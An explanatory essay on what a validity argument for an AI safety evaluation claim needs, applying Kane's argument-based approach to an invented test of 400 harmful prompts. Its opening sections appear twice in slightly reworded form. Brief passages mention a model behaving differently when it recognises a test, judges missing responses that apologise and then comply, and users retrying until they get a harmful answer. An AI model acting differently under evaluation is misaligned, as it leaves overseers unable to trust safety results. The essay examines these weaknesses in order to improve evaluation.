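# What a validity argument for an AI safety evaluation claim would have to contain

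## How a rater's score becomes a claim that a model is safe

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model does when someone asks it for something harmful, or when it has an opportunity to cause harm. Companies that develop large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) run these tests before a release and publish the results in a safety report, which some of them call a system card or model card. The reports contain numbers, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refused, and claims about how safe the model is. A validity argument lays out each step from the numbers to a claim and evaluates the evidence for that step. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have disagreed for about a century over what people can justifiably conclude from a test score.

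Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) inform release criteria, marketing, procurement and public policy, although they are a poor guide to how a system performs once people use it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that rules like this often don't specify what counts as valid evidence, so developers keep a good deal of discretion over the prompts, scoring and thresholds behind their own claims.

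### From prompts to a sentence in a report

Evaluators write or collect prompts, run the model on each one, and store its responses. A rater then scores each response. The rater can be a person, but in large evaluations it is usually an automated judge, a second language model that works from written instructions about what counts as unsafe. If the judge grades on a scale, the evaluators pick a threshold above which a response counts as unsafe. They combine the scores into an aggregate, most often a percentage, and someone at the company writes a sentence about what it means.

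The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A developer has 400 prompts, each a harmful request, in 40 groups of 10. The prompts in each group are variations on one underlying request. The model answers each prompt once, and one automated judge marks 8 of the 400 responses (2%) as unsafe. The developer gives this figure in its safety report and writes that the model "is safe to release".

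The judge assessed 400 pieces of text, but that sentence is about everything the model will do for every user. Because of this difference, it is hard to say exactly what makes the sentence reasonable, though most readers would probably find it so at first sight.

### Constructs and reliability

The 2% matters mainly as a sign of something else, perhaps the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testing specialists call such an attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and mathematical ability are constructs, and so is harmfulness in a language model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that there is often no objective label that settles whether a response is unsafe, so evaluators have to infer it from signs such as compliance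 with a malicious request or usable detail.

Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other raters, other prompts or repeated runs. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise, gives this a simple form. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is the variance of the true scores (T) divided by the variance of the observed scores (X). It equals 1 when all the differences between observed scores come from differences between true scores, and 0 when they all come from noise.

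The name "true score" is a little misleading, because T includes any mistake that the procedure makes every time. T is the average score a test taker would get over many repetitions of the same procedure. If the judge in the example passes every response that opens with an apology, regardless of what follows, it will do so on every run and the 2% will look very steady. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also concludes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of the construct.

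### A short history of validity

For the first half of the twentieth century, validity was a statistic. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* explains that testers measured how well scores predicted some criterion, which stood for the real value of the attribute. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks. The employer does not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, and the test is valid for the employer's purpose if scores correlate with later performance at work.

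Checking a test against a criterion works when everyone accepts the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl were writing about the many cases where no such criterion exists. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but it is only initial evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure how much students care about academic success. To decide between these interpretations, a researcher has to ask what else would be true under each. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness would favour anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims would count against academic ambition.

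Most safety claims about AI models are in this position. The closest thing to a criterion is the harm a model contributes to after release, which is known too late to inform the decision to release it. So the developer with the 2% has to address rival interpretations of that figure. The model may refuse harmful requests, or it may refuse anything that contains alarming words. If the second is true, it should also refuse innocent questions that use those words and help with harmful requests phrased in bland language. Those predictions are easy to test, but the 2% figure alone doesn't test them.

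Cronbach and Meehl counted construct validity as one of four types, alongside two kinds of prediction and the question of whether a test's items sample the right content. Samuel Messick thought there was only one type. His *Validity* (1987) treated the others as lines of evidence about what scores mean, and he set out the view at length in a 1989 chapter that Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* called a landmark. His 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this definition, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. The same 2% could be good support for "the model refuses most requests like these" and poor support for "the model is safe to release". The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues later disagreed with Messick, holding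 that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores.

Messick also wrote that two threats to validity are present in every assessment. Construct under-representation means the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of what it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in the scores that comes from anything else. It can make a test too hard, as when a history exam demands so much reading that weak readers fail it, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A language model trained on the test prompts has the same advantage as those pupils.

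Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, and their results give a rough idea of how exposed current safety tests are to these threats. Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. An outsider checking whether the others cover the right things has little to compare them with. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one response. That looks like under-representation if the claim concerns a model that will hold long conversations or carry out tasks on a computer. They coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

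Grounding a benchmark in an accepted framework is also fairly weak evidence that it is valid. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ranked 13 open models from least to most safe within each category and compared the rankings across benchmarks. The mean correlation between rankings was 0.84 for fraud and deception but 0.29 for privacy (1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation). They call this analysis exploratory because prompts with the same category label may not test the same thing. For the same reason, a reader can't assume that "privacy" has a settled meaning in a safety report.

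### Data, warrant, claim and rebuttal

In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin gives a way to lay out the missing reasoning. He starts from what happens when someone challenges an assertion, which he calls the claim. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers with data, the facts behind the claim. The challenger may also ask "How do you get there?" To answer that, the speaker needs a warrant rather than more facts. A warrant is a general rule that justifies the step from that kind of data to that kind of claim.

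In Toulmin's example, the data are that a man named Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that he is a British subject. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Because such rules have exceptions, the claim takes the qualifier "presumably", and the argument needs room for a rebuttal, a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply. CNRS, the French national research centre, reproduces the full version, in which the rule holds unless both of Harry's parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American.

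In the invented safety report, the data are the judge's 400 scores and the claim is that the model is safe to release. The developer has not written down a warrant, qualifier or rebuttal. The warrant would have to be something like "if a judge marks 2% of responses to prompts like these as unsafe, we may conclude that the model is safe to release". I suspect few people at the company would endorse that warrant if it were written out.

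## How a rater's score becomes a claim that a model is safe

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model does when someone asks it for something harmful or when it has an opportunity to cause harm. Companies that develop large language models (the systems behind chatbots and AI agents) run these tests before a release and publish results in a safety report, which some call a system card or model card. The reports contain numbers, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused, and claims about how safe the model is. A validity argument is an account of each step from the numbers to a claim, with an evaluation of the evidence for that step. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have disagreed for about a century over what conclusions a test score justifies.

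Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) inform release criteria, marketing, procurement and public policy, although they are a poor guide to how a system performs once people use it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that such rules often don't specify what counts as valid evidence, so developers keep considerable discretion over the prompts, scoring and thresholds behind their own claims.

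### From prompts to a sentence in a report

Evaluators first write or collect prompts, the inputs for the model. They run the model on each prompt and store its response. A rater scores each response. The rater can be a person, but in large evaluations it is usually an automated judge, a second language model with written instructions on what counts as unsafe. If the judge grades on a scale, the evaluators pick a threshold above which a response counts as unsafe. They combine the scores into an aggregate, most often a percentage, and someone at the company writes a sentence about what the aggregate means.

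Later sections return to the following invented example. A developer has 400 prompts, made up of 10 variations on each of 40 harmful requests. The model answers each prompt once. One automated judge scores the 400 responses and marks 8 (2%) unsafe. In its safety report, the developer gives the 2% figure and writes that the model "is safe to release".

Many readers would probably find that sentence reasonable at first, but saying why it is reasonable is harder, because the judge assessed 400 pieces of text and the sentence is about everything the model will do for every user.

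### Constructs and reliability

The 2% is of interest mainly as a sign of an underlying attribute, perhaps the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testing specialists call such an attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and mathematical ability are constructs, and so is the harmfulness of a language model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that there is often no objective label for whether a response is unsafe, so evaluators have to infer it from signs such as compliance with a malicious request or usable detail.

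Reliability is how far a score would stay the same with other raters, other prompts or repeated runs. Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise, gives this a simple form. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is the variance of true scores (T) divided by the variance of observed scores (X). It equals 1 when all the differences between observed scores come from differences between true scores, and 0 when they all come from noise.

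The name "true score" is a little misleading. T is the average a test taker would get over many repetitions of the same procedure, so any mistake the procedure makes every time is part of T. Suppose the judge in the example passes every response that opens with an apology, whatever follows. It will do so on every run, so the 2% will look very steady. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can likewise reproduce the same score while leaving out much of the construct.

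### A short history of validity

For the first half of the twentieth century, validity was a statistic. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, testers measured how well scores predicted some criterion, which stood for the real value of the attribute. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer gives applicants a test with blocks to predict their performance at work and does not care whether they can manipulate blocks. The test is valid for that purpose if its scores correlate with later performance.

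This works when everyone accepts a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl were writing about the many cases in which no such criterion exists. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That figure shows how well the test predicts sweating, but it is only initial evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. To decide between the two interpretations, a researcher has to ask what else each would predict. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness would favour anxiety, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims would count against ambition.

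Most safety claims about AI models are in this position. The closest thing to a criterion is the harm a model contributes to after release, which the developer can't observe before deciding whether to release it. The developer with the 2% therefore has to address rival interpretations of that figure. The model may refuse harmful requests, or it may refuse anything that contains alarming words. If it is reacting to the words, it should also refuse innocent questions that use them and help with harmful requests phrased in bland language. Evaluators can test those predictions, but the 2% alone is not evidence for or against them.

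Cronbach and Meehl still counted construct validity as one of four types, alongside two kinds of prediction and the question of whether a test's items sample the right content. Samuel Messick thought there was only one. His *Validity* (1987) treated the other three as facets of construct validity, as did his 1989 chapter, which Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* called a landmark. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restated the view, defining validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this definition, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself. The same 2% could be good evidence that the model refuses most requests like these but poor evidence that it is safe to release. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues later disagreed, arguing that a test is valid only if the attribute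 it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores.

Messick also named two threats to validity that, he wrote, are at work in every assessment. Construct under-representation means that the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard, as when a school exam in another subject demands so much reading that weak readers fail it. It can also make a test too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. A language model whose training data included the test prompts has much the same advantage as those pupils.

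Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* Only 79 of them (38%) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. An outsider has little to compare the others with when judging whether they cover the right things. Of the 210, 143 (68%) rely on isolated single-turn interactions, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one response. If the claim concerns a model that will hold long conversations or carry out tasks on a computer, that looks like under-representation. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

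Grounding a benchmark in an outside document also does fairly little to establish what it measures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They ranked 13 open models by safety within each category and compared the rankings across benchmarks. The rankings agreed well for fraud and deception, with a mean correlation of 0.84 (1 would be an identical order and 0 no relation), but the correlation for privacy was 0.29. They call this analysis exploratory because prompts with the same category label may not test the same thing. That is also a problem for anyone who reads "privacy" in a safety report and assumes it has a settled meaning.

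### Data, warrant, claim and rebuttal

The reasoning that the invented report leaves unstated can be laid out using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme in *The Uses of Argument*. Toulmin starts with someone challenging an assertion, which he calls the claim. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers with data, the facts behind the claim. If the challenger asks "How do you get there?", more facts will not answer the question. The speaker needs a warrant, a general rule that justifies the step from data of this kind to claims of this kind.

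In Toulmin's example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that he is a British subject. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Because such rules have exceptions, the claim takes the qualifier "presumably", and the argument must allow for a rebuttal, a circumstance in which the warrant does not apply. In the full version, as reproduced by the French national research centre CNRS, the warrant applies unless both of Harry's parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American.

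In the invented safety report, the data are the judge's 400 scores and the claim is that the model is safe to release. The developer has not written down a warrant, qualifier or rebuttal. The warrant would have to be something like "if a judge marks 2% of responses to prompts like these as unsafe, one may conclude that the model is safe to release". Few people at the company would be likely to endorse that rule if it were stated so plainly. Running another 400 prompts would not help much, since it would add data without supplying the warrant.

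### Four inferences, and how each can fail

One problem is that the rule covers several steps at once. The usual way to separate them, from the psychometrician Michael Kane, is into four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Each takes the statement before it as data and needs its own warrant. They apply to the invented example as follows.

| Inference | Starting statement | Statement it leads to | A possible rebuttal |
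|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge marked 8 of 400 responses unsafe | 8 of the 400 responses were unsafe | The judge misses harmful content in polite or technical prose |
| Generalization | 8 of the 400 responses were unsafe | About 2% would be unsafe over all similar prompts, runs and raters | The 40 underlying requests happened to be ones that the model handles well |
| Extrapolation | About 2% would be unsafe on tests like this | The model is rarely unsafe in real use | Real users persist over many turns, or give the model tools |
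| Decision | The model is rarely unsafe in real use | The model is safe to release | The rare failures are severe, or the number of users is very large |

**Scoring.** A safety score nearly always needs a preliminary argument that the judge's marks are correct. Toulmin allowed for a challenger who disputes the facts themselves, in which case such an argument has to settle them before the main one can go on. Khan and Hadfield-Menell show how much a score can depend on the scoring procedure. They generated each response once and passed the same text to the scoring procedures of all five benchmarks. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own procedure rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. The procedures apply different thresholds. The one behind the 97% counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the one behind the 12% checks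 for specific harmful details.

The 97% should count for less because it comes from a small, old judge model that no longer distinguishes between current responses, and the researchers left it out of most comparisons. Without it, the figures for identical text still range from 12% to 45%. Not all of this spread is error, since a judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still apply a definition of "unsafe" that the report's reader would not share. In the invented example, the judge's 8 marks could all follow its rubric while dozens of other responses explain a harmful method without numbered steps.

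**Generalization.** Even if exactly 8 responses were unsafe, the 2% rate might not hold for other prompts of the same sort. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which applies validity theory to machine learning, gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generalization: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The invented test may not meet the second condition, because ten variations on one request are not ten independent requests.

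Freiesleben and Zezulka's main case is ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by following the original recipe, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how good any model is. This is awkward for safety reports, because "is safe" is a claim about an absolute level. The field has also been slow to report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and according to *EvalSafetyGap*'s count from that review, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

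**Extrapolation.** A result can hold for every prompt of the same sort and still mislead about use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) names two requirements that matter here: the test inputs have to represent what the model will meet in deployment, and passing has to be evidence of an underlying safety property "rather than of having learned to pass". A model could satisfy the generalization inference completely, refusing 98% of all blunt one-line requests for harmful help, and give way when a user spreads the same request over twenty friendly messages. Tests that would reveal this have been scarce. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey in which, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of interaction between people and the system. (Some authors draw the boundary elsewhere; Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" for the step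 from one benchmark to other benchmarks.)

**Decision.** Even with an accurate forecast of how a model will behave in use, the decision to release it depends on how much harm each failure does, how many people will use the model and how much risk the developer will accept. This is why safety engineers in other industries ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks of a particular activity are adequately controlled. Yu and colleagues give a rough illustration, using a model that failed 0.6% of the time on a test of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They combine that rate with estimates of how often users try such attacks, how often infringement leads to litigation and what courts award, and arrive at an expected liability of around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform and 100 to 1,000 times as much for a very large one. They offer this only as an order of magnitude.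 The failure rate is the same on both platforms, but a company might well accept it on one and not on the other. Most benchmarks give little help in judging severity, since only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of harm.

Some inferences can also pass while others fail within one evaluation. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on a scale of model capability, audited that scale against all four inferences. Scoring failed because most of the benchmark items that the audit could test behaved differently for models from different years. Generalization was not established. Extrapolation passed, since measured capability rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside criteria. The decision inference also passed, although one pattern in the evidence was the opposite of what was expected. The scale measures capability, so the audit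 applies to safety only as an illustration, but it shows why passing a later step is weak evidence that an earlier one holds. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of a validity argument to a bridge, where one failed span can be enough to prevent crossing.

An assessment can be published without claiming that every step of its validity argument is supported. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme that assigns maturity levels to AI agents, lists the four inferences and states that it has evidence only for parts of scoring and generalization. The developer in the invented example has not yet shown even that the judge scores correctly. By the same standard, it could report that one automated judge marked 8 of 400 responses unsafe, but it could not say that the model "is safe to release" until it had evidence for the rest of the argument.

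## The argument view: validity belongs to a stated use of the scores

Michael Kane agrees with Messick that only a proposed interpretation or use of test scores can be valid. On his view, whether the 400-prompt test in the invented example is valid has no answer until the developer proposes one. Kane set out his approach in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), developed it in a 1992 article and a 2006 handbook chapter, and restated it in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013).

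In one of Kane's examples, pupils read passages and answer questions about them. A school could interpret the scores as skill at answering questions about passages, as reading comprehension, or as a sign of verbal aptitude or intelligence. The pupils' answers are the same each time, but each interpretation rests on different assumptions, so a single verdict on the test could hardly be right for all four. The first interpretation is likely to be the most solid, though Kane adds that it may be the least interesting.

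Kane also complained that the testing literature of 1990 explained how to run each kind of validity study but gave little help in choosing between them, beyond the advice that more sources of evidence are better than fewer. He thought this encouraged testers to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. If testers first state how they interpret the scores, they can work out which evidence they need from the assumptions behind that interpretation.

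### One argument to state the claim, another to test it

Kane's method uses two arguments. The interpretation/use argument, which he called the interpretive argument in 1990, lists the inferences and assumptions that lead from scores to a conclusion or an action. The validity argument evaluates that reasoning with evidence.

Kane illustrates this with a college that uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The interpretation/use argument assumes that students need some algebra to succeed in calculus, that the test measures that algebra without much error, and that the pass mark is in the right place. Kane points out that it also assumes the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, students who pass the test would gain little from the remedial course, and sorting students is better than redesigning calculus so that everyone can follow it. These additional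 assumptions could all be false even if the test measured algebra perfectly. The claim "safe to release" probably depends on similar unstated assumptions, such as that the developer will notice serious failures after release and be able to correct them.

Kane expected most flaws to lie in assumptions like these, since errors of logic are easier to find and fix. His procedure has six steps, which testers may have to repeat:

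1. State the interpretation/use argument as clearly as possible.
2. Judge how plausible it is, using existing evidence.
3. Revise the argument or the test.
4. Identify the most doubtful assumptions that remain.
5. Run studies that could show those assumptions to be false.
6. Evaluate the revised argument, and go back if it is not good enough.

The first three steps build a case, and the last three challenge it. Kane compares this to Karl Popper's account of science as conjecture and refutation. A developer that has only written a grading rubric and tried it on some responses is still on the first three steps.

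### Weak inferences and ambitious claims

Kane wrote that an interpretive argument is "no stronger than its weakest links". He doesn't put numbers on plausibility, but suppose, for illustration, that a conclusion needs all four inferences to hold, and a reader gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that all four hold cannot exceed 0.5, and if they are independent it is about 0.38. Raising the 0.95 to 0.99 brings the joint probability to only 0.40, while raising the 0.5 to 0.6 brings it to 0.46. Kane therefore tells testers to study their most doubtful assumptions, since more evidence for something everyone already believes adds little.

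However, a failed inference undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. If the algebra test turns out to depend heavily on reading skill, the college can no longer support its conclusion about algebra or its conclusion about readiness for calculus. If the test predicts calculus results poorly because the instructor teaches the necessary algebra anyway, the conclusion about algebra can still hold. In the abstract of his 2013 paper, Kane states more generally that rejecting a use of scores does not necessarily invalidate the underlying interpretation, and that validating the interpretation does not validate the use. The developer in the example could therefore establish the 2% beyond reasonable doubt and still have no case for release.

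More ambitious claims need more evidence because they rest on more assumptions. The claim "The model refused 392 of these 400 prompts" assumes little beyond correct scoring. "The model rarely helps anyone do harm" also depends on assumptions about users, languages, long conversations and the model's tools, any of which could be false.

### The *Standards* and the English test

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition takes the same view of validity and lists five sources of evidence for it: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences of testing. It doesn't tie each source to one of Kane's inferences, so the matching below is approximate.

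The second column describes the TOEFL, an English test that universities use in admissions. Its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), summarises the evidence in *Validity Evidence Supporting the Interpretation and Use of TOEFL iBT Scores*. The third column contains suggestions for the invented example.

| Source of evidence | What ETS gathered for the TOEFL | What the developer could gather for the 2% | Inference it mainly supports |
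|---|---|---|---|
| Test content | Surveys of staff and students; recordings of speech on campus | A comparison of the 40 requests with harmful requests that users really send | Extrapolation |
| Response processes | Analyses of essays and speech; studies of how raters reach a score | A check that the judge's stated reasons follow the rubric | Scoring |
| Internal structure | Factor analyses, which test whether the parts of the test relate as theory predicts | Whether the 10 variations on a request get similar results | Generalization |
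| Relations to other variables | Links with grades, course placements and self-assessments | Whether models that do better on the test also have fewer confirmed cases of misuse | Extrapolation |
| Consequences | Long-term study of the test's effects on teaching | Whether the release rule rewards models that refuse innocent requests | Decision |

Test content fits awkwardly into Kane's chain of inferences. It bears on extrapolation, but testers have to consider it before there are any scores to extrapolate from. Chapelle, Enright and Jamieson, who worked on the TOEFL argument, dealt with this by adding inferences to the chain. The designers had first looked for a theory of language proficiency to build the test on, but problems with that approach led them to organise the work around the validity argument instead. Their version has six inferences. Evaluation, generalization and utilization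 correspond roughly to Kane's scoring, generalization and decision. Extrapolation keeps its name, and the other two are new.

The first inference, domain description, is that the tasks on the test draw out the abilities that matter in the setting of interest, here a university. To support it, researchers collected 1.67 million words of spoken language at four universities and analysed its features. ETS then used the recordings as models for its listening passages but did not put unedited excerpts in the test, because many required knowledge of subjects like mathematics or contained American references that foreign students might miss. ETS gave up some realism to keep irrelevant difficulty out of the scores. Safety evaluators face a similar choice when they tidy up real users' requests to make them easier to score.

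Explanation comes between generalization and extrapolation. It attributes the expected score to a construct, which for the TOEFL is academic language proficiency. One small study, of 36 test takers, found that essays with higher scores were longer, more grammatical and richer in vocabulary, as expected if the scores reflect that proficiency. ETS reports that larger studies replicated the findings. A study of 200 speech samples found only modest differences between proficiency levels. In the invented example, the developer would have to show at this step that the model refuses requests because they are harmful, not just because they contain alarming words. Kane's four inferences don't include a separate step for this. That seems to me a good reason to prefer six inferences when a claim names a construct such as "harmlessness".

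In *Does an argument-based approach to validity make a difference?* (2010), Chapelle and colleagues compared Kane's approach with the 1999 edition of the *Standards* and concluded that Kane's adds some new and useful concepts and practices. They had spent years building a validity argument of this kind, so they were well informed but not entirely neutral.

### Two adaptations to AI

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn Kane's approach into a formula for machine-learning benchmarks:

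M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the set of additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) and A together imply I. If an assumption is false, the inference may still be true, but the benchmark no longer gives a reason to believe it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend four steps: define the intended inference, specify the conditions under which it is valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and constrain the inference to fit the evidence. Safety reports most need the last step, which the paper's second case study illustrates well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used survey data on 4,242 American families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a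 layoff. These low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than any inherent unpredictability of life outcomes. The survey had 12,942 variables, a very large number for so few families, and later interviews turned up important facts it had never recorded, such as one child's strong social network outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

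For generalization they start from two quantities. The empirical error is the average error on the test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of items, xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct label and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The expected error R(f) is the average penalty over the population the items came from. If ℓ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise, the developer's empirical error is 8/400, or 0.02.

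Inferring R(f) from R̂(f) is safe under the three conditions from the previous section, but weaker conditions can be enough. For example, developers can reuse test items to some extent, but the margin of error may grow substantially, so they may need a larger sample. A developer that has adjusted its model several times after seeing results on the same 400 prompts should allow for a larger margin of error.

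The formula needs a correction before it fits safety tests. In an image benchmark, each picture comes with a label yᵢ. A safety prompt usually has no such label, and the automated judge determines ℓ from the response. Freiesleben and Zezulka list five kinds of inference but leave out scoring, so a developer that followed their list could omit it even though everything else depends on it.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) begin with the claim. They ask whether it concerns a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't, and whether the evaluators measured that or something else. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the paper requires.

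Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score might support the claim that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects. That claim concerns the same thing the test measures, so the main questions are whether the items cover the subjects and whether the result holds in other settings. A broader claim is that the model answers specialised scientific questions in general, including ones without answer options. The broadest is that it has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialisation. For a construct like general reasoning, Salaudeen and colleagues want evidence that the test reflects the construct's internal structure, agrees with other measures of it and does not simply track something unrelated, such as memorization. They add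 that the field still lacks an explicit map of how AI constructs relate to each other and to observable behaviour. Without one, a claim that a model "is harmless" has little support, even if the model does well on every test.

They also let evaluators work backwards, from existing scores to the claims those scores can support. This helps because the people who make a claim often did not design the test. The developer in the example could keep its 2% figure and look for a more modest claim that it supports. Working backwards also creates a problem, which I discuss below.

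### The argument for the invented example

"Safe to release" is too vague for Kane's first step because it doesn't specify what the developer will release or to whom. If the product is a text chatbot for the general public, with no tools or internet access, the interpretation/use argument could run as follows.

| Inference | Assumption | Possible rebuttal | A study that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
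| Scoring | The judge marks a response unsafe when a qualified person using the same definition would | The judge passes responses that apologise and then comply | Experts re-score all 400 responses without seeing the judge's marks |
| Generalization | The 40 requests are typical of the harmful requests that the claim covers, and so is the model's single answer to each prompt | On repeated runs, the model answers prompts that it refused the first time | Other writers supply new requests, and the model answers each one several times |
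| Extrapolation | The model treats harmful requests from real users as it treats the test prompts | The model recognises the prompts as a test and refuses more often | Evaluators compare the results with conversations from a limited trial |
| Decision | At the expected rate of unsafe responses, the benefits of release outweigh the harm | People who want a harmful answer keep trying until they get one | Analysts estimate the harm that persistent users could do |

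The last rebuttal is serious because a small risk per attempt can add up over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe response (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but a rate per response is clearly the wrong measure of what a determined person can obtain.

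The decision inference also needs more than a comparison of benefits and harms. Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions for it from Kane: the decision rule must reflect the value of the outcomes, be fair to different groups, and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with other rules. A rule such as "release any model below 3%" might fail the second condition if the model is much less safe in some languages. It might fail the third if it led developers to train their models on prompts that resemble the test.

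I would check scoring first, even though extrapolation looks like the weakest inference here, because all the other inferences depend on scoring and it is quick to check. One expert could re-score the whole set in about 33 hours, at five minutes a response. If the expert found 20 more unsafe responses, the rate would be 7%, and the developer would have to revise its claim before paying for a trial with users.

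### Objections and Kane's replies

Kane wanted to stop testers from choosing evidence for its convenience, but his method still lets them choose which argument to support. He acknowledges that interpretations are "made, not found" and that a tester may sometimes strengthen the case for validity by changing the interpretation to fit the data. A developer could therefore write a narrow argument, support it well and announce that it has "validated" its evaluation.

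Kane replies that a narrow argument supports only a narrow conclusion. A developer that drops every assumption about real users also gives up any claim about real use, and outside critics can point to assumptions it has hidden. I think the logic is sound, but it depends on somebody holding the developer to its own wording. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* notes that discussion of validity has concentrated on the interpretations and uses that test developers intend. A journalist or customer who sees "2% unsafe" next to "validated" may draw the broad conclusion anyway. Writing the argument down before running the test would help, because readers could then see what the developer changed afterwards.

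Kane also accepts that there is no rule for when the evidence is sufficient. Checking an assumption brings in further assumptions, so a tester who tried to check them all would never finish. He proposes that testers, like scientists, treat an assumption as background knowledge unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. A psychologist who measures reaction times with an electronic timer, for example, doesn't re-test the physics behind the timer. When no highly doubtful assumptions remain, the argument is "good enough for the present", but a new challenge can reopen it at any time.

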